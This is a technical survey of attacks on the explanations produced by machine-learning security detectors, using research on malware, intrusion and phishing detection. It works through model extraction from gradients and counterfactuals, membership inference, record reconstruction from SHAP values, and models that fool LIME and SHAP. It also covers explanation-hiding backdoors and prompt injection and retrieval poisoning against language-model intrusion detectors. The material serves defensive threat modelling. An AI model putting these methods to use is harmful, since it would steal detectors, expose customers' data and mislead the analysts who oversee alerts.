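precision = changed features that push towards "benign" ÷ all changed features

error = changed features that push towards "malicious" ÷ all changed features

The two need not add up to 1, because some changes have no effect. Amich and Eshete count an altered input as strongly correlated with the changes made to it if its precision is above 0.5.

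On average across the eight models, 45% of the altered inputs fell short of that mark, and 36% of the changes pushed in the wrong direction. The most striking case was a random forest that detected malware by its behaviour. According to LIME, 61% of the changes made the altered files look more malicious, yet the detector's accuracy fell from 96% to about 19% on the altered inputs.

The attack may have been wasteful and succeeded because the useful changes outweighed the rest. Alternatively, as Amich and Eshete suggest, the explanations may have been wrong, because LIME's linear fit may suit a random forest poorly. For malware detectors that used static features (those read from a file without running it), over 95% of altered inputs were strongly correlated with the changes, compared with 33% to 67% for those that used recorded behaviour.

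Explanations can still help an attacker. In a second experiment, Amich and Eshete consulted the explanation first and changed only the features that pushed the detector towards the correct verdict. Accuracy on the altered inputs fell by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. The extra drop was 29 points for one detector with static features but less than half a point for another, which the unguided attack had already fooled most of the time.

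The random forest's accuracy fell to zero, even though LIME still rated 51% of the changes as pushing the wrong way. The guidance worked as a filter but did not accurately explain what fooled the model. These results also come from feature space. The attack on the behavioural detectors only added features, such as extra calls to Windows functions. A real program could often make such additions, but Amich and Eshete did not build or run any altered programs.

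An unreliable explanation hinders some attackers much more than others. A malware author with a copy of the detector can test each suggestion and discard the bad ones. The intruder in the accounts office has only one stolen explanation and cannot see the detector's next verdict, so they have to follow its suggestions without testing them before the real upload.

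## Explanations that reveal the model, its training data or the data being explained

An attacker can also profit from an explanation without changing any file or traffic, because the explanation may contain confidential information. Who suffers depends on what the attacker learns:

| Attack | What the attacker obtains | Who suffers first |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | A copy of the detector | The company that built it |
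| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | Whoever supplied the record, or a vendor that wanted to keep it secret |
| Reconstruction | The values in the record that the explanation describes | The customer or employee whose traffic or file the detector examined |

A threat model needs separate entries for leaks of the model, its training data and the data being explained, because a measure that stops one leak may not stop the others. Researchers have tested all three mostly on images, credit records and census data, and rarely on security data.

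### A linear model's weights from one gradient

A linear detector multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose one scores uploads by their size in megabytes and by a night feature, which is 1 at night and 0 during the day:

score = 0.05 + 0.0005 × size + 0.25 × night

The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each feature rises. Here it equals the model's weights, (0.0005, 0.25), for every upload. An attacker who receives one gradient therefore has both weights, and can find the constant, 0.05, by subtracting the weighted features from a single score. If the alarm threshold is 0.50, the attacker knows that any night-time upload below 400 megabytes will pass.

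Someone who saw only scores could solve the same problem with three well-chosen queries, one for each unknown number. With 500 features they would need 501, but one gradient and one score would still be enough.

Many classifiers also use a sigmoid function to convert the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that the attacker can then recover a feature's weight just by dividing its gradient by score × (1 − score). If the score is 0.8 and a feature's gradient is 0.032, its weight is 0.032 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.2.

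They also proved that gradients can reveal a neural network with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on its weights. Such a network divides the input space into regions and behaves like a linear model within each, so the gradient changes only at the borders. The attacker uses binary search along a line through this space to find a border. The difference between the gradients on its two sides gives the weights of one hidden unit, apart from their sign. After doing this for every unit, the attacker finds the signs by solving linear equations. The number of queries depends on the number of hidden units but not on the number of features.

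For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the target's predictions and its gradients. On images of handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but took 1,000 queries when trained on labels alone. Gradients cut the number of queries about a hundredfold for a similar network on colour photographs, but only tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Smoothing the gradients by averaging them over noisy copies of the image, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference.

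These are early results from image classifiers, and later attacks on harder targets needed far more queries. Oksuz and colleagues describe one, MEGEX, that had no access to real images and used gradients to cut the number of queries from 20 million to 2.5 million. Even the lower number would stand out on most services. In another image experiment, by Yan and colleagues, training the copy on explanations as well as predictions raised its accuracy by between 1.25 and 9.25 percentage points.

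The algebra applies to any linear detector, whatever data it uses. The savings seen in the experiments may extend to neural networks that process bytes or flows, provided the service returns a number for every input. A coloured heat map or a list of the top five features gives an attacker much less information, and ordinary decision trees have no usable gradient.

Attributions can also help an attacker choose queries. AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues, used LIME and SHAP to select the features to vary next. It closely copied a logistic-regression model of breast-cancer data with 100 queries, but pixel-level explanations did not help it copy an image model.

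### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

An attacker learns from a label which side of the decision boundary an input lies on. A counterfactual also helps the attacker locate the boundary, which must lie between the input and its counterfactual.

Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactual explanations to copy a model that predicts income from census records. They trained a surrogate on the inputs and their counterfactuals, and after 1,000 queries it agreed with the original about 93% of the time. They assumed the attacker knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features varied together. Models were easier to copy when the service returned several different counterfactuals per input, although users benefit from that variety.

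A surrogate trained this way can slightly misplace the boundary, because the counterfactuals lie close to it and the original inputs may not. Wang and colleagues corrected this by submitting each counterfactual as a new query. The reply is a second counterfactual, just across the boundary on the original input's side, so the attacker has points close to the boundary on both sides.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, went further and recovered decision trees and random forests exactly. Their attack relies on the fact that a tree splits the input space with straight cuts, each at a fixed value of one feature. It works as follows, with two features scaled from 0 to 1:

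1. The attacker submits the centre of the space, (0.5, 0.5), and asks for the closest counterfactual.
2. The service returns (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the model must have a cut where that feature equals 0.4.
3. The attacker divides the space at 0.4 and submits the centre of each part, asking for counterfactuals only within that part. In the upper part, this reveals a cut at 0.7 on the first feature.
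4. If a part contains no counterfactual, the model gives the same verdict everywhere in it, and the attacker leaves it alone.

When no parts remain, the copy agrees with the original on every input. An attacker who runs out of queries earlier still has a usable approximation.

The number of queries depends on how the cuts combine. Khouna and colleagues derive a formula by which two features with ten cuts each take at most 241 queries, but ten features with ten cuts each could take about 52 billion. The second figure assumes that neighbouring cells always get different verdicts, like the colours on a chessboard, and ordinary trees are much simpler. Copying a forest of many trees on hundreds of features exactly could still take a very large number of queries.

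Random forests are common in intrusion detection, so this attack is more relevant to security than most work on images. However, Khouna and colleagues tested it on credit, census and similar records, and they assume that the service always finds the closest counterfactual and lets the attacker choose the region to search. Many counterfactual tools guarantee neither, so exact recovery is better treated as a worst case. A service that lets customers specify which features may change, and by how much, is closer to that worst case.

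### Extraction of security models

Kuppa and Le-Khac provide the most direct evidence from security data. They attacked gradient-boosted trees and neural networks through an interface that returned a prediction and a counterfactual. The counterfactuals gave them extra examples of each class, which they used to train a copy of the model. According to a review by Oksuz and colleagues, this worked better than copying from predictions alone, so the counterfactuals probably helped. The review doesn't say how much better it worked.

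In Sánchez Collado's dissertation, the attacker stole the S7 industrial detector without using explanations, by copying the model from the operators' reactions. This theft was the first step of the replay attack described earlier, and SHAP, LRP and LIME were used only afterwards.

The detector used more than 200 features for each minute of traffic, including the number of packets, their average length and counts of particular byte patterns at the end of packets. The original model was a random forest, while the copy was a neural network. Sánchez Collado does not report how often the two agreed. The replay attack's success shows that they shared a weakness, but not that the copy was accurate overall.

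A second experiment in the dissertation assumes that an insider already has the model file and wants to smuggle its contents out of the organisation. The model is a detector for MMS traffic that turns packets into greyscale images before classifying them. The insider hides the model's weights and settings in the lowest bit of the pixel values, and the images then leave through a normal channel, such as the exchange of threat intelligence with other companies. Sánchez Collado compared three ways of choosing the pixels. The method guided by explanations from Integrated Gradients or SHAP coped less well with large amounts of data and distorted the images more than the simpler methods.

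Because outsiders can seldom query an intrusion detector, Sánchez Collado expects attackers to steal the model through malware or insiders. The threat model for an internal detector should therefore rank theft of the model file above extraction through explanations. Extraction may rank higher for a public scanner that returns counterfactuals or full attributions.

### Signals that a record was in the training data

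The standard membership attack looks for records on which the model's error is unusually low. Explanations provide other signals, which mostly depend on how far a record lies from the decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records, so the model classifies them with confidence.

Shokri and colleagues used the variance of a record's attribution scores to infer whether the record was in the training data. Far from the decision boundary, small changes in the features hardly affect the output, so gradient-based scores are all close to zero. Near the boundary, the scores are larger and more varied. For example, if one file has scores of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.01, and another has 0.60, −0.45 and 0.30, the variances are about 0.0002 and 0.195, so the attacker would guess that the first file was in the training data.

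The tests covered tabular data and images. Raw gradients generally leaked more than Integrated Gradients or LRP, and LIME gave no useful signal. An attack that used the whole list of scores did slightly better than one that used only their variance. The amount of leakage depended on the number of features and classes, and on overfitting, where a model learns details of its training data that don't hold for new data.

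Distance to a counterfactual is a more direct measure. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, studied counterfactuals that tell people how to reverse a decision such as a loan refusal. Their simple attack classifies a record as training data if the distance to its counterfactual exceeds a chosen threshold.

A record can also be far from the boundary because it is an easy case. The stronger attack allows for this by training other models on data the attacker has collected and measuring distances to their boundaries. The attacker then checks whether the record's distance from the real model's boundary is unusual for a record that was not in the training data.

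The attacker saw only one counterfactual per record but knew how the owner had trained the model and generated the counterfactuals. The table gives the results of the stronger attack as AUC, a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1:

| Data | Gradient-based counterfactuals | Random search | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.507 |
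| Home-equity credit | 0.583 | 0.503 | 0.679 |
| Diabetes patients | 0.505 | 0.505 | No counterfactuals found |

Only two of the eight results are clearly better than guessing, and both come from the credit data. In the best case, the attack correctly flagged 5.13% of the training records and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If half of an attacker's candidate records were in the training data, about 84% of the flagged records would be training records. If only one candidate in a hundred was, that share would fall to about 5%.

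To get the best result, Pawelczyk and colleagues also had to reverse their rule, because training records were closer to their counterfactuals than other records were. They suggest this happened because a generative model tends to produce examples that resemble its training data. An attacker who assumed that training records are always further from their counterfactuals would have done worse than chance.

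These datasets had fewer than 50 features, and detectors often use far more. On artificial data, the attack became more effective as the number of features grew, especially against large networks. This is a concern for malware detectors with hundreds of features, but Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test one.

### Adding counterfactuals to an existing attack

*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) compares membership attacks that use counterfactuals as additional information with attacks that don't. In both, the attacker queries the target, trains imitation models on the replies, and learns how those models respond to records inside and outside their own training data.

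When the target model used brainwave recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. The attacker found more of the training records, but precision, the share of records identified as training data that actually were, rose only from 70% to 71%.

Some of the apparent benefit of counterfactuals may come from a poor baseline. When the target used differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model reveals about any one record, the accuracy of the attack without counterfactuals fell as low as 26%. Random guessing gives about 50%, and reversing every answer would have given 74%. The 58% result is less open to this objection because it is better than chance. Counterfactuals also mostly improved the attack on a second dataset, of Wi-Fi signals with 529 features, but neither dataset came from a security tool.

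### XposedMIA, with one query per record

Most strong membership attacks need many queries or a set of imitation models. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs neither. It uses an explanation to estimate an input's distance from the model's decision boundary, then compares that estimate with a threshold.

For LIME, the estimate comes from the simple linear model that LIME fits around the record:

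distance = |linear model's score − 0.5| ÷ length of its list of weights

If the weights are 0.3 and 0.4, their length is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A score of 0.9 is 0.4 above the 0.5 threshold, so the distance to the boundary is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. LIME can leak membership even though Shokri and colleagues found no useful signal in it, because they looked at statistics of the scores, while Hamdache and colleagues use the scores to locate a boundary. The formula requires every weight and the linear model's constant term, so a dashboard that shows only the top five weights would not be enough.

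For a counterfactual, the distance is simply how far it lies from the original record. The attack had the following success rates, where 50% is guessing:

| Data | Features | LIME | NICE | Growing Spheres | Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping) | 600 | 85% | 84.8% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| Location (places visited) | 446 | 71% | 74.0% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| Texas-100 (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 64% | 62.7% | 82.0% | 76.3% |
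| Adult (census income) | 14 | No useful signal | 50.6% | 49.2% | 49.1% |

NICE, Growing Spheres and Wachter are methods of finding counterfactuals. The census model leaked almost nothing, probably because it had few features and performed about equally well on its training data and on new data. The hospital data had ten times as many features as the shopping data but was harder to attack, so more features do not always mean more leakage.

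A missing explanation can also help reveal whether a record was in the training data. On the hospital data, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 95.9% of records outside the training data but only 78.4% of those inside it, presumably because the training records were too far from the decision boundary for its search to reach. An error message from the service when no counterfactual is found could therefore leak information.

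A single query is enough only after the attacker has calibrated the attack. Calibration needs about 30 records known to be inside or outside the training data or, for counterfactuals, about 20 to 30 from inside and as many from outside. The attacker uses these records to set the threshold and to learn whether training records tend to lie nearer to the boundary or further away. With too few records, the threshold is unreliable. On the shopping data, it was 10.76 with two records and 5.72 with 30.

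Hamdache and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have such records from helping to train a shared model or from a leak. A company that contributed samples to a joint malware detector would know some of the training files. A lone malware author usually would not, because submitting a file to a scanner does not prove that the vendor trained on it.

None of these datasets contains malware or network traffic. Kuppa and Le-Khac did run a membership attack with counterfactuals on security data, but they measured its overall accuracy, which can hide a small group of easily identified records. Malware also comes in families of similar files, so an attack may not reveal whether the vendor has a malware author's tool or a close relative of it, though either answer could be useful to the author.

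Other kinds of explanation can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. Naretto and colleagues found that a simplified model published to explain a classifier could reveal more about the training data than the classifier itself. Liu and colleagues used explanations to choose which pixels to change and reported strong results, though the explanations accounted for only part of the success.

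### Working back from an explanation to the record

Reconstruction attacks use an explanation to recover the record it explains. With SHAP and a linear model, this takes only simple arithmetic, provided the features vary independently. SHAP measures what happens to the average score when the actual value of a feature replaces its mean in the reference set. In a linear model, the other features add the same amount either way, so the order in which SHAP fills them in makes no difference:

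contribution = weight × (actual value − mean)

Dividing by the weight and adding the mean gives

actual value = contribution ÷ weight + mean

In the linear detector described earlier, the weight for upload size is 0.0005. Suppose that the average upload is 60 megabytes and that a stolen report lists a contribution of +0.42 for upload size. The upload was therefore 0.42 ÷ 0.0005 + 60 = 900 megabytes.

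An attacker who doesn't know the weight or the mean can find both with two queries of their own. If an upload of 100 megabytes gets a contribution of 0.02 and one of 300 megabytes gets 0.12, the weight is 0.10 ÷ 200 = 0.0005. The mean is 100 − 0.02 ÷ 0.0005 = 60. These values apply to other customers only if the service uses the same model and reference set for all of them.

Many alert reports show the feature values next to the contributions, so an attacker who steals a report can read them directly. An attacker needs the formula only when someone has removed the values to make the report safe to share. If "900 megabytes" has been deleted but its contribution, "+0.42", remains, the attacker can still calculate the size to within 10 megabytes, even though the contribution is rounded to two decimal places.

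Android malware detectors use many features that are either present or absent, and these are even easier to recover. If an app permission has a weight of 0.3 and one app in ten requests it, its contribution is +0.27 when the app requests it and −0.03 when it does not. An attacker who knows that the weight is positive can tell from the contribution's sign alone whether the app requests the permission.

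The service calculates the contributions from the record it has just received, so the report contains information about that record. The attack therefore does not depend on memorised training data, and a leaked report can expose details of a customer's files even if the customer forbids the security company to train on them. Differential privacy during training does not prevent this, because it protects the training records and not new inputs.

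### Reconstruction beyond linear models

Toma and Kikuchi proved that the recovery is exact for linear regression with exact SHAP values. For other models, using census, banking and credit-card data, they searched for an input whose explanation matched the reported one. The results varied with the model and the search method. The simple formula fails when a feature has a weight of zero, or when correlated features share credit for a prediction.

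In the attack by Luo and colleagues, the attacker first practises on their own records and does not need a formula. Oksuz and colleagues report that it worked on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, against neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable. The features that most influenced the model's output were the easiest to recover, and in an alert those are often the features that made the traffic look suspicious.

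Explanations can reveal attributes that the model was never given. Duddu and Boutet removed attributes such as race and sex from the data but could still infer them from explanations, because other features were correlated with them. An explanation of a model's decision about an employee's network traffic might similarly suggest a medical appointment or a job search, though they did not test network data.

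A heat map that explains a prediction about an image keeps some of the image's layout. Zhao and colleagues recovered images more accurately from heat maps combined with predictions than from predictions alone. In security, this is most relevant to phishing detectors that examine screenshots, where a heat map might reveal part of a private page.

The harm also depends on what the detector reads. In the accounts office, a successful attack would not reveal the accounts, because the flow record never contained them. A detector that reads the raw bytes of a file could in principle expose much more. None of the four reconstruction studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed tested such a detector. Three used tables of personal or financial records, and the fourth used images.

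## False or misleading explanations shown to security analysts

An intruder can escape detection even after a night-time upload triggers an alert, if the explanation leads the analyst to dismiss the upload as a routine backup. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) distinguishes attacks that change only the explanation from attacks that also change the verdict. Analysts can also draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation that nobody has tampered with.

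| Case | Example from the accounts office |
|---|---|
| The verdict stays the same and the explanation changes | The detector flags the upload, but the explanation lists the port and leaves out the size and the hour |
| The verdict and the explanation change together | The detector passes the upload as benign, and the explanation lists harmless features that seem to justify this |
| The explanation is sound but the decision is bad | The explanation correctly lists the size and the hour, and the analyst assumes that a backup was running |

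A false explanation of an alert can do harm as soon as an analyst reads it, but a false explanation of a benign verdict matters mainly when someone reviews what the detector has passed, for example after an incident or before buying the product.

### Models that behave differently when LIME or SHAP queries them

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how the supplier of a model could control its explanations. LIME and SHAP both query the model with altered copies of a record. Many of these copies combine values that never occur together in real data, so a classifier can learn to recognise them.

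The attacker combines a model f, which makes the decisions the attacker wants, with a harmless-looking model ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data

e(x) = ψ(x) if x looks artificial

The attacker builds the part that chooses between them by altering copies of real records as LIME or SHAP would, then training a classifier to tell the copies from the originals. Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 trees.

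Suppose a dishonest supplier sells a detector that never flags traffic to one particular server. The detector sends real flows to f, which looks at the destination address, so stolen data can leave for that server unnoticed. When a customer runs LIME on one of these flows, the detector sends most of the altered copies to ψ, which looks only at size and time. The explanation therefore lists size and time, and the detector looks ordinary to the customer.

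The original experiments used three datasets from outside security, covering criminal records, local crime rates and credit, with between 1,000 and 6,172 records each. The hidden model based its decisions entirely on race or gender, yet Slack and colleagues report that the explanations did not show these attributes as important for any test record. A later defence, from *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), reduced the effect of the attack. It worked better for SHAP than for LIME because SHAP's artificial inputs are more realistic.

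This attack belongs in a team's threat model if the team buys its detector or if an insider could replace the model file. An intruder who can only send traffic through the detector cannot carry it out.

### Backdoors that also control the explanation

An ordinary backdoor leaves a clue. If a hidden trigger makes the detector pass a piece of malware, an explanation of that verdict may highlight the trigger. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, removed the clue by training a neural network on explanations as well as labels. For each training example, the network minimises

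(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × difference from the target explanation

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the explanation counts. For inputs without the trigger, the target is the original model's explanation, so the network seems normal. For inputs with the trigger, the attacker chooses the target. This gives three versions of the attack:

- **Fooling** keeps the verdict and replaces the explanation with a pattern of the attacker's choice.
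- **A red herring** changes the verdict and directs the explanation to irrelevant features.
- **Full disguise** changes the verdict but keeps the explanation that the original model would have given.

Full disguise works well for images but makes little sense for malware, because the explanation would still highlight malicious features in a file the detector had labelled benign. Noppel and colleagues therefore used a red herring against an Android malware classifier. The classifier labelled malware carrying the trigger as benign, and the explanation highlighted benign features regardless of which malicious ones the app contained.

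*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024), a paper on defending against these backdoors, points out that the attacks essentially fine-tune an existing model, so the attacker does not have to train one from scratch. But the attacker does need to control the training process or be able to replace the finished model. The method also requires calculating how the explanation changes as the network's parameters change. This is impossible for ordinary decision trees, so this form of the attack does not threaten the random forests common in intrusion detection.

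Anyone with that much access could plant an ordinary backdoor anyway. The added danger is that a team might inspect the explanations, find nothing odd and conclude that the model is clean.

### Six attacks on the explanations of security tools

Most early work on false explanations used images or personal records. In *Explainable but Vulnerable* (October 2025), Mia and Pritom tried six published attacks on detectors of phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent shopping websites. The datasets ranged from 1,140 websites to more than 235,000 phishing and legitimate pages. The models were logistic regression, XGBoost (a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees) and two neural networks, although not every attack could be used on every model.

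All six attacks are meant to change the explanation without changing the verdict. Four come from research on discrimination, where the aim is to hide a model's use of a protected attribute such as race. For the security versions, Mia and Pritom chose one feature per dataset to hide, such as whether a web page uses HTTPS or whether a connection involved failed logins.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Result |
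|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | The model's scores, through a wrapper around the model | Hid the feature, though two variants failed in the phishing example |
| Scaffolding, the attack by Slack and colleagues | The model, through a wrapper | Hid the feature on every dataset |
| Makrut | The model's parameters | Hid or demoted the feature on every dataset |
| Biased sampling | SHAP's reference data | Distorted the overall ranking, most clearly for linear models and neural networks |
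| Data poisoning | The record being explained | Almost no effect |
| Black-box attack | The record being explained | Succeeded on 8% of website records and none of the others |

In the phishing example, output shuffling moved HTTPS from the second most important feature for XGBoost to the bottom of the list. On the website data, scaffolding removed the domain's age, which had always ranked third, from LIME's top five features. Makrut cut the average relevance of failed logins in the intrusion detector from 0.35 to 0.14, but it also lowered the detector's F1 score from 82.1% to 76.9%, which a team might notice.

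The four successful attacks all need access to the model, its scores or the data behind the explanations. Only the two that nearly failed are open to anyone who can submit a file or send traffic. This fits the review by Pachl and colleagues, which found that attacks on explanations usually require an insider's knowledge.

However, the failures are weaker evidence than the successes. The black-box attack's inventors reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on Android malware, but they published no code. Mia and Pritom had to rebuild the attack from its description and tested it on only 50 records per dataset. Their version took up to 22 hours to process those records and produced domain names with a fractional number of characters. The data-poisoning attack, which despite its name altered a single record here and not the training set, also produced unrealistic values. It barely changed the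 order of the features, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 1, where 1 means no change.

In biased sampling, the attacker changes only which records SHAP uses for comparison. The model and the training data stay the same, so a checksum on the model file would not reveal the change. The reference sets in these tests held at most 100 records. A team that protects its model carefully may still keep SHAP's reference data in an ordinary project folder.

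### How stable SHAP explanations are under attack

An attack meant to change a model's verdict can also disturb the explanation. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured both effects on four datasets, one of phishing addresses and three of network traffic. They used two attacks on a neural network and three on random forests and XGBoost models. Each attack could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

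Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy as the permitted change grows from zero to that limit. For XGBoost on the phishing data, the index was 0.98 under the ZOO attack, almost the same as the model's accuracy with no attack, and 0.36 under Square Attack.

The near-perfect score was an artefact of how ZOO works. ZOO nudges one feature at a time and uses the response to estimate which direction will harm the model most. But a decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds. A tree with a threshold at 60 megabytes gives the same output for 900 megabytes as for 901. ZOO's estimates are therefore close to zero, and its changes are effectively random. Giving it more queries did not help on the phishing data. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that work, so regions of constant output do not stop it. The gap between the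 two attacks appeared on all four datasets and barely varied when Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

For explanations, they defined an explainability stability index. It starts from drift, the average absolute change in the SHAP values:

index = 1 − average of (drift at each size of change ÷ drift at the largest size)

If the drift grows steadily from zero to its maximum, the average ratio is 0.5 and so is the index. If even the smallest change to the input causes nearly all of the drift, the index is close to 0. The index in this table comes from inputs that ZOO had altered:

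| Dataset | XGBoost robustness, ZOO | XGBoost robustness, Square Attack | XGBoost stability | Random forest stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.140 |

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to change a verdict can still mislead an analyst. The index alone does not establish this, because it measures each model's drift relative to that model's own maximum. If every score in an explanation moved by 0.001 immediately and then stopped changing, the index would also be low, although no analyst would notice the difference.

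On the encrypted-traffic data, XGBoost scored as more stable than the random forest under Square Attack (0.176 against 0.093), even though its SHAP values moved by up to 0.101 per feature and the random forest's by no more than 0.010. The two SHAP figures are not directly comparable, because XGBoost's are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities. Still, 0.101 for each of 83 features adds up to more than 8 in log-odds, a large change to an explanation. Square Attack also flips many verdicts, so this is not a case of the explanation changing on its own.

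It is also uncertain which of the two models has the more stable explanations. Across five random seeds, the random forest's explanations were more stable in all five runs on UNSW-NB15 but in only three on NF-ToN-IoT. None of the attacks included a check that real traffic could have the altered values.

An analyst usually sees only the few highest-ranked features, so it is useful to know whether an attack changes that list. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) compared the top ten features before and after an attack, using 100 records from each of three datasets of connected-device traffic. The attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to a record that flips the verdict, so any change in the explanation comes with a change in the verdict.

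A faithful explanation should change when the detector's verdict does, but LIME's top ten features changed less than SHAP's. On one dataset, LIME kept highlighting irrelevant features after the verdict had flipped. SHAP's top features more often included those that DeepFool had altered to flip the verdict. A team that chose its explanation method by stability alone might therefore pick the one from which analysts learn less about the detector.

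### Written explanations from language models

Some security tools use a language model to write their explanations in prose. Unlike a feature attribution, which can only divide a score among the detector's features, a written explanation can contain any claim. Some of those claims may come from the attacker, who controls much of the text these tools read, including file names, web addresses and the strings inside a program.

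*ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack on language models that analyse program files. The attacker adds a section to the malware with a short claim about what the program is and a few plausible reasons for its behaviour. Unlike packing and encryption, this leaves the malicious evidence visible. The text-extraction tool works correctly, but the language model misinterprets the extracted text. The planted text can be short because the model receives only selected strings, not the whole file. Some seemingly helpful additions backfired in small pilot tests, so an attacker may need to experiment.

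Text can also come from a database. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant documents and gives them to the language model along with the question. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) presents an intrusion detector built this way. The detector describes each new flow in words, retrieves the five most similar flows from a store of 2,000 labelled examples, and asks a language model to classify the new one. Another component then writes an incident report for the analyst.

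The assumed attacker can add documents to the store, perhaps through a shared threat-intelligence feed. In the poisoning attack, these documents describe real attacks but are labelled "benign". Without poisoning, the detector had an F1 score of 0.270 on 499 test flows, averaged equally over ten types of traffic. Adding one or two false documents made no difference. Adding 1% (20 documents) lowered the score to 0.265, and adding 30% lowered it to 0.167.

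In the other attack, prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction or a false statement in a document that the detector retrieves. Apurba and colleagues tried five versions, ranging from direct commands to a polite note that the traffic had been verified as benign. Between 0.6% and 2.4% of verdicts flipped when the model was given one planted document and four clean ones, compared with between 35% and 55% when it was given only the planted document. The clean documents evidently weakened the attack. An attacker whose text appeared in several of the five documents might flip many more verdicts, but the experiment did not test this.

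The study's defence moves suspicious documents down the ranking. Apurba and colleagues' "recovery" figures compare the defended detector under attack with an undefended one that is not under attack. When both detectors faced the same poisoning, the defence made little difference or did slight harm. With 30% poisoning, for example, the defended detector scored 0.154 and the undefended one 0.167. The defence did more harm under prompt injection when the model read five documents. It lowered the F1 score by between a fifth and a third for three of the five planted texts, in the worst case from 0.240 to 0.161. Apurba and colleagues explain that moving the planted document down also changes the order of the clean ones.

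These results are better evidence about verdicts than about written explanations, because Apurba and colleagues did not test the quality of the incident reports. They can't say whether a report based on planted text would convince an analyst. The detector was also weak before any attack. XGBoost scored 0.678 on the same flows. The language model was Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, so the rates may be quite different for a tool built on a current model.

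A threat model should still list every place where outsiders can supply text that such a tool reads. In the accounts office, that might include the name of the infected laptop. An intruder with no access to the detector or its database could rename the laptop "backup-server-02", and a language model might then describe the upload as a scheduled backup.

### What studies of analysts found

All of these attacks depend on analysts acting on what they read. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendation about an alert, in an experiment with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation, for a total of 96 decisions per type. One of the four types, the hybrid, showed a confidence bar and let the reader open a written explanation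 underneath.

| Measure | Confidence display | Written explanation | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

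Written explanations were the fastest to use, but novices tended to trust them too much, sometimes accepting them uncritically. Counterfactual explanations led to more correct decisions than written ones but took longer and felt like more work. An attacker planting a false claim would therefore probably do best with a written explanation, at least where junior staff handle the alerts.

In Rajhans's study, participants changed up to 23% of their decisions after reading an explanation. This is the study's closest evidence that a false explanation could alter a decision, but it did not include false explanations or alerts without explanations. People may also treat a false explanation differently, for example by checking the alert more carefully when the explanation doesn't fit the other evidence. Mia and Pritom cite earlier research in which users relied more on a model's accuracy than on its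 explanations. They infer that users will also accept a false explanation from an accurate model, but the finding could equally mean that explanations have little influence on users' decisions.

In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people working in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts, and interviewed 24 analysts. The study recorded opinions and habits, and recruited some participants through other participants' contacts. Participants were willing to accept explanations even from a less accurate system if the explanations seemed relevant and came with evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases.

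The interviews also suggest which false explanations would matter. Analysts sorting new alerts said they looked first for known warning signs, such as a malicious domain, and for the next step to take. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores at that point. A manipulated SHAP chart might therefore go unread during the first review, while a short summary citing a fake backup schedule would supply the kind of context analysts said they wanted. The chart could do more harm later, when a senior analyst investigates how the detector reached its verdict.

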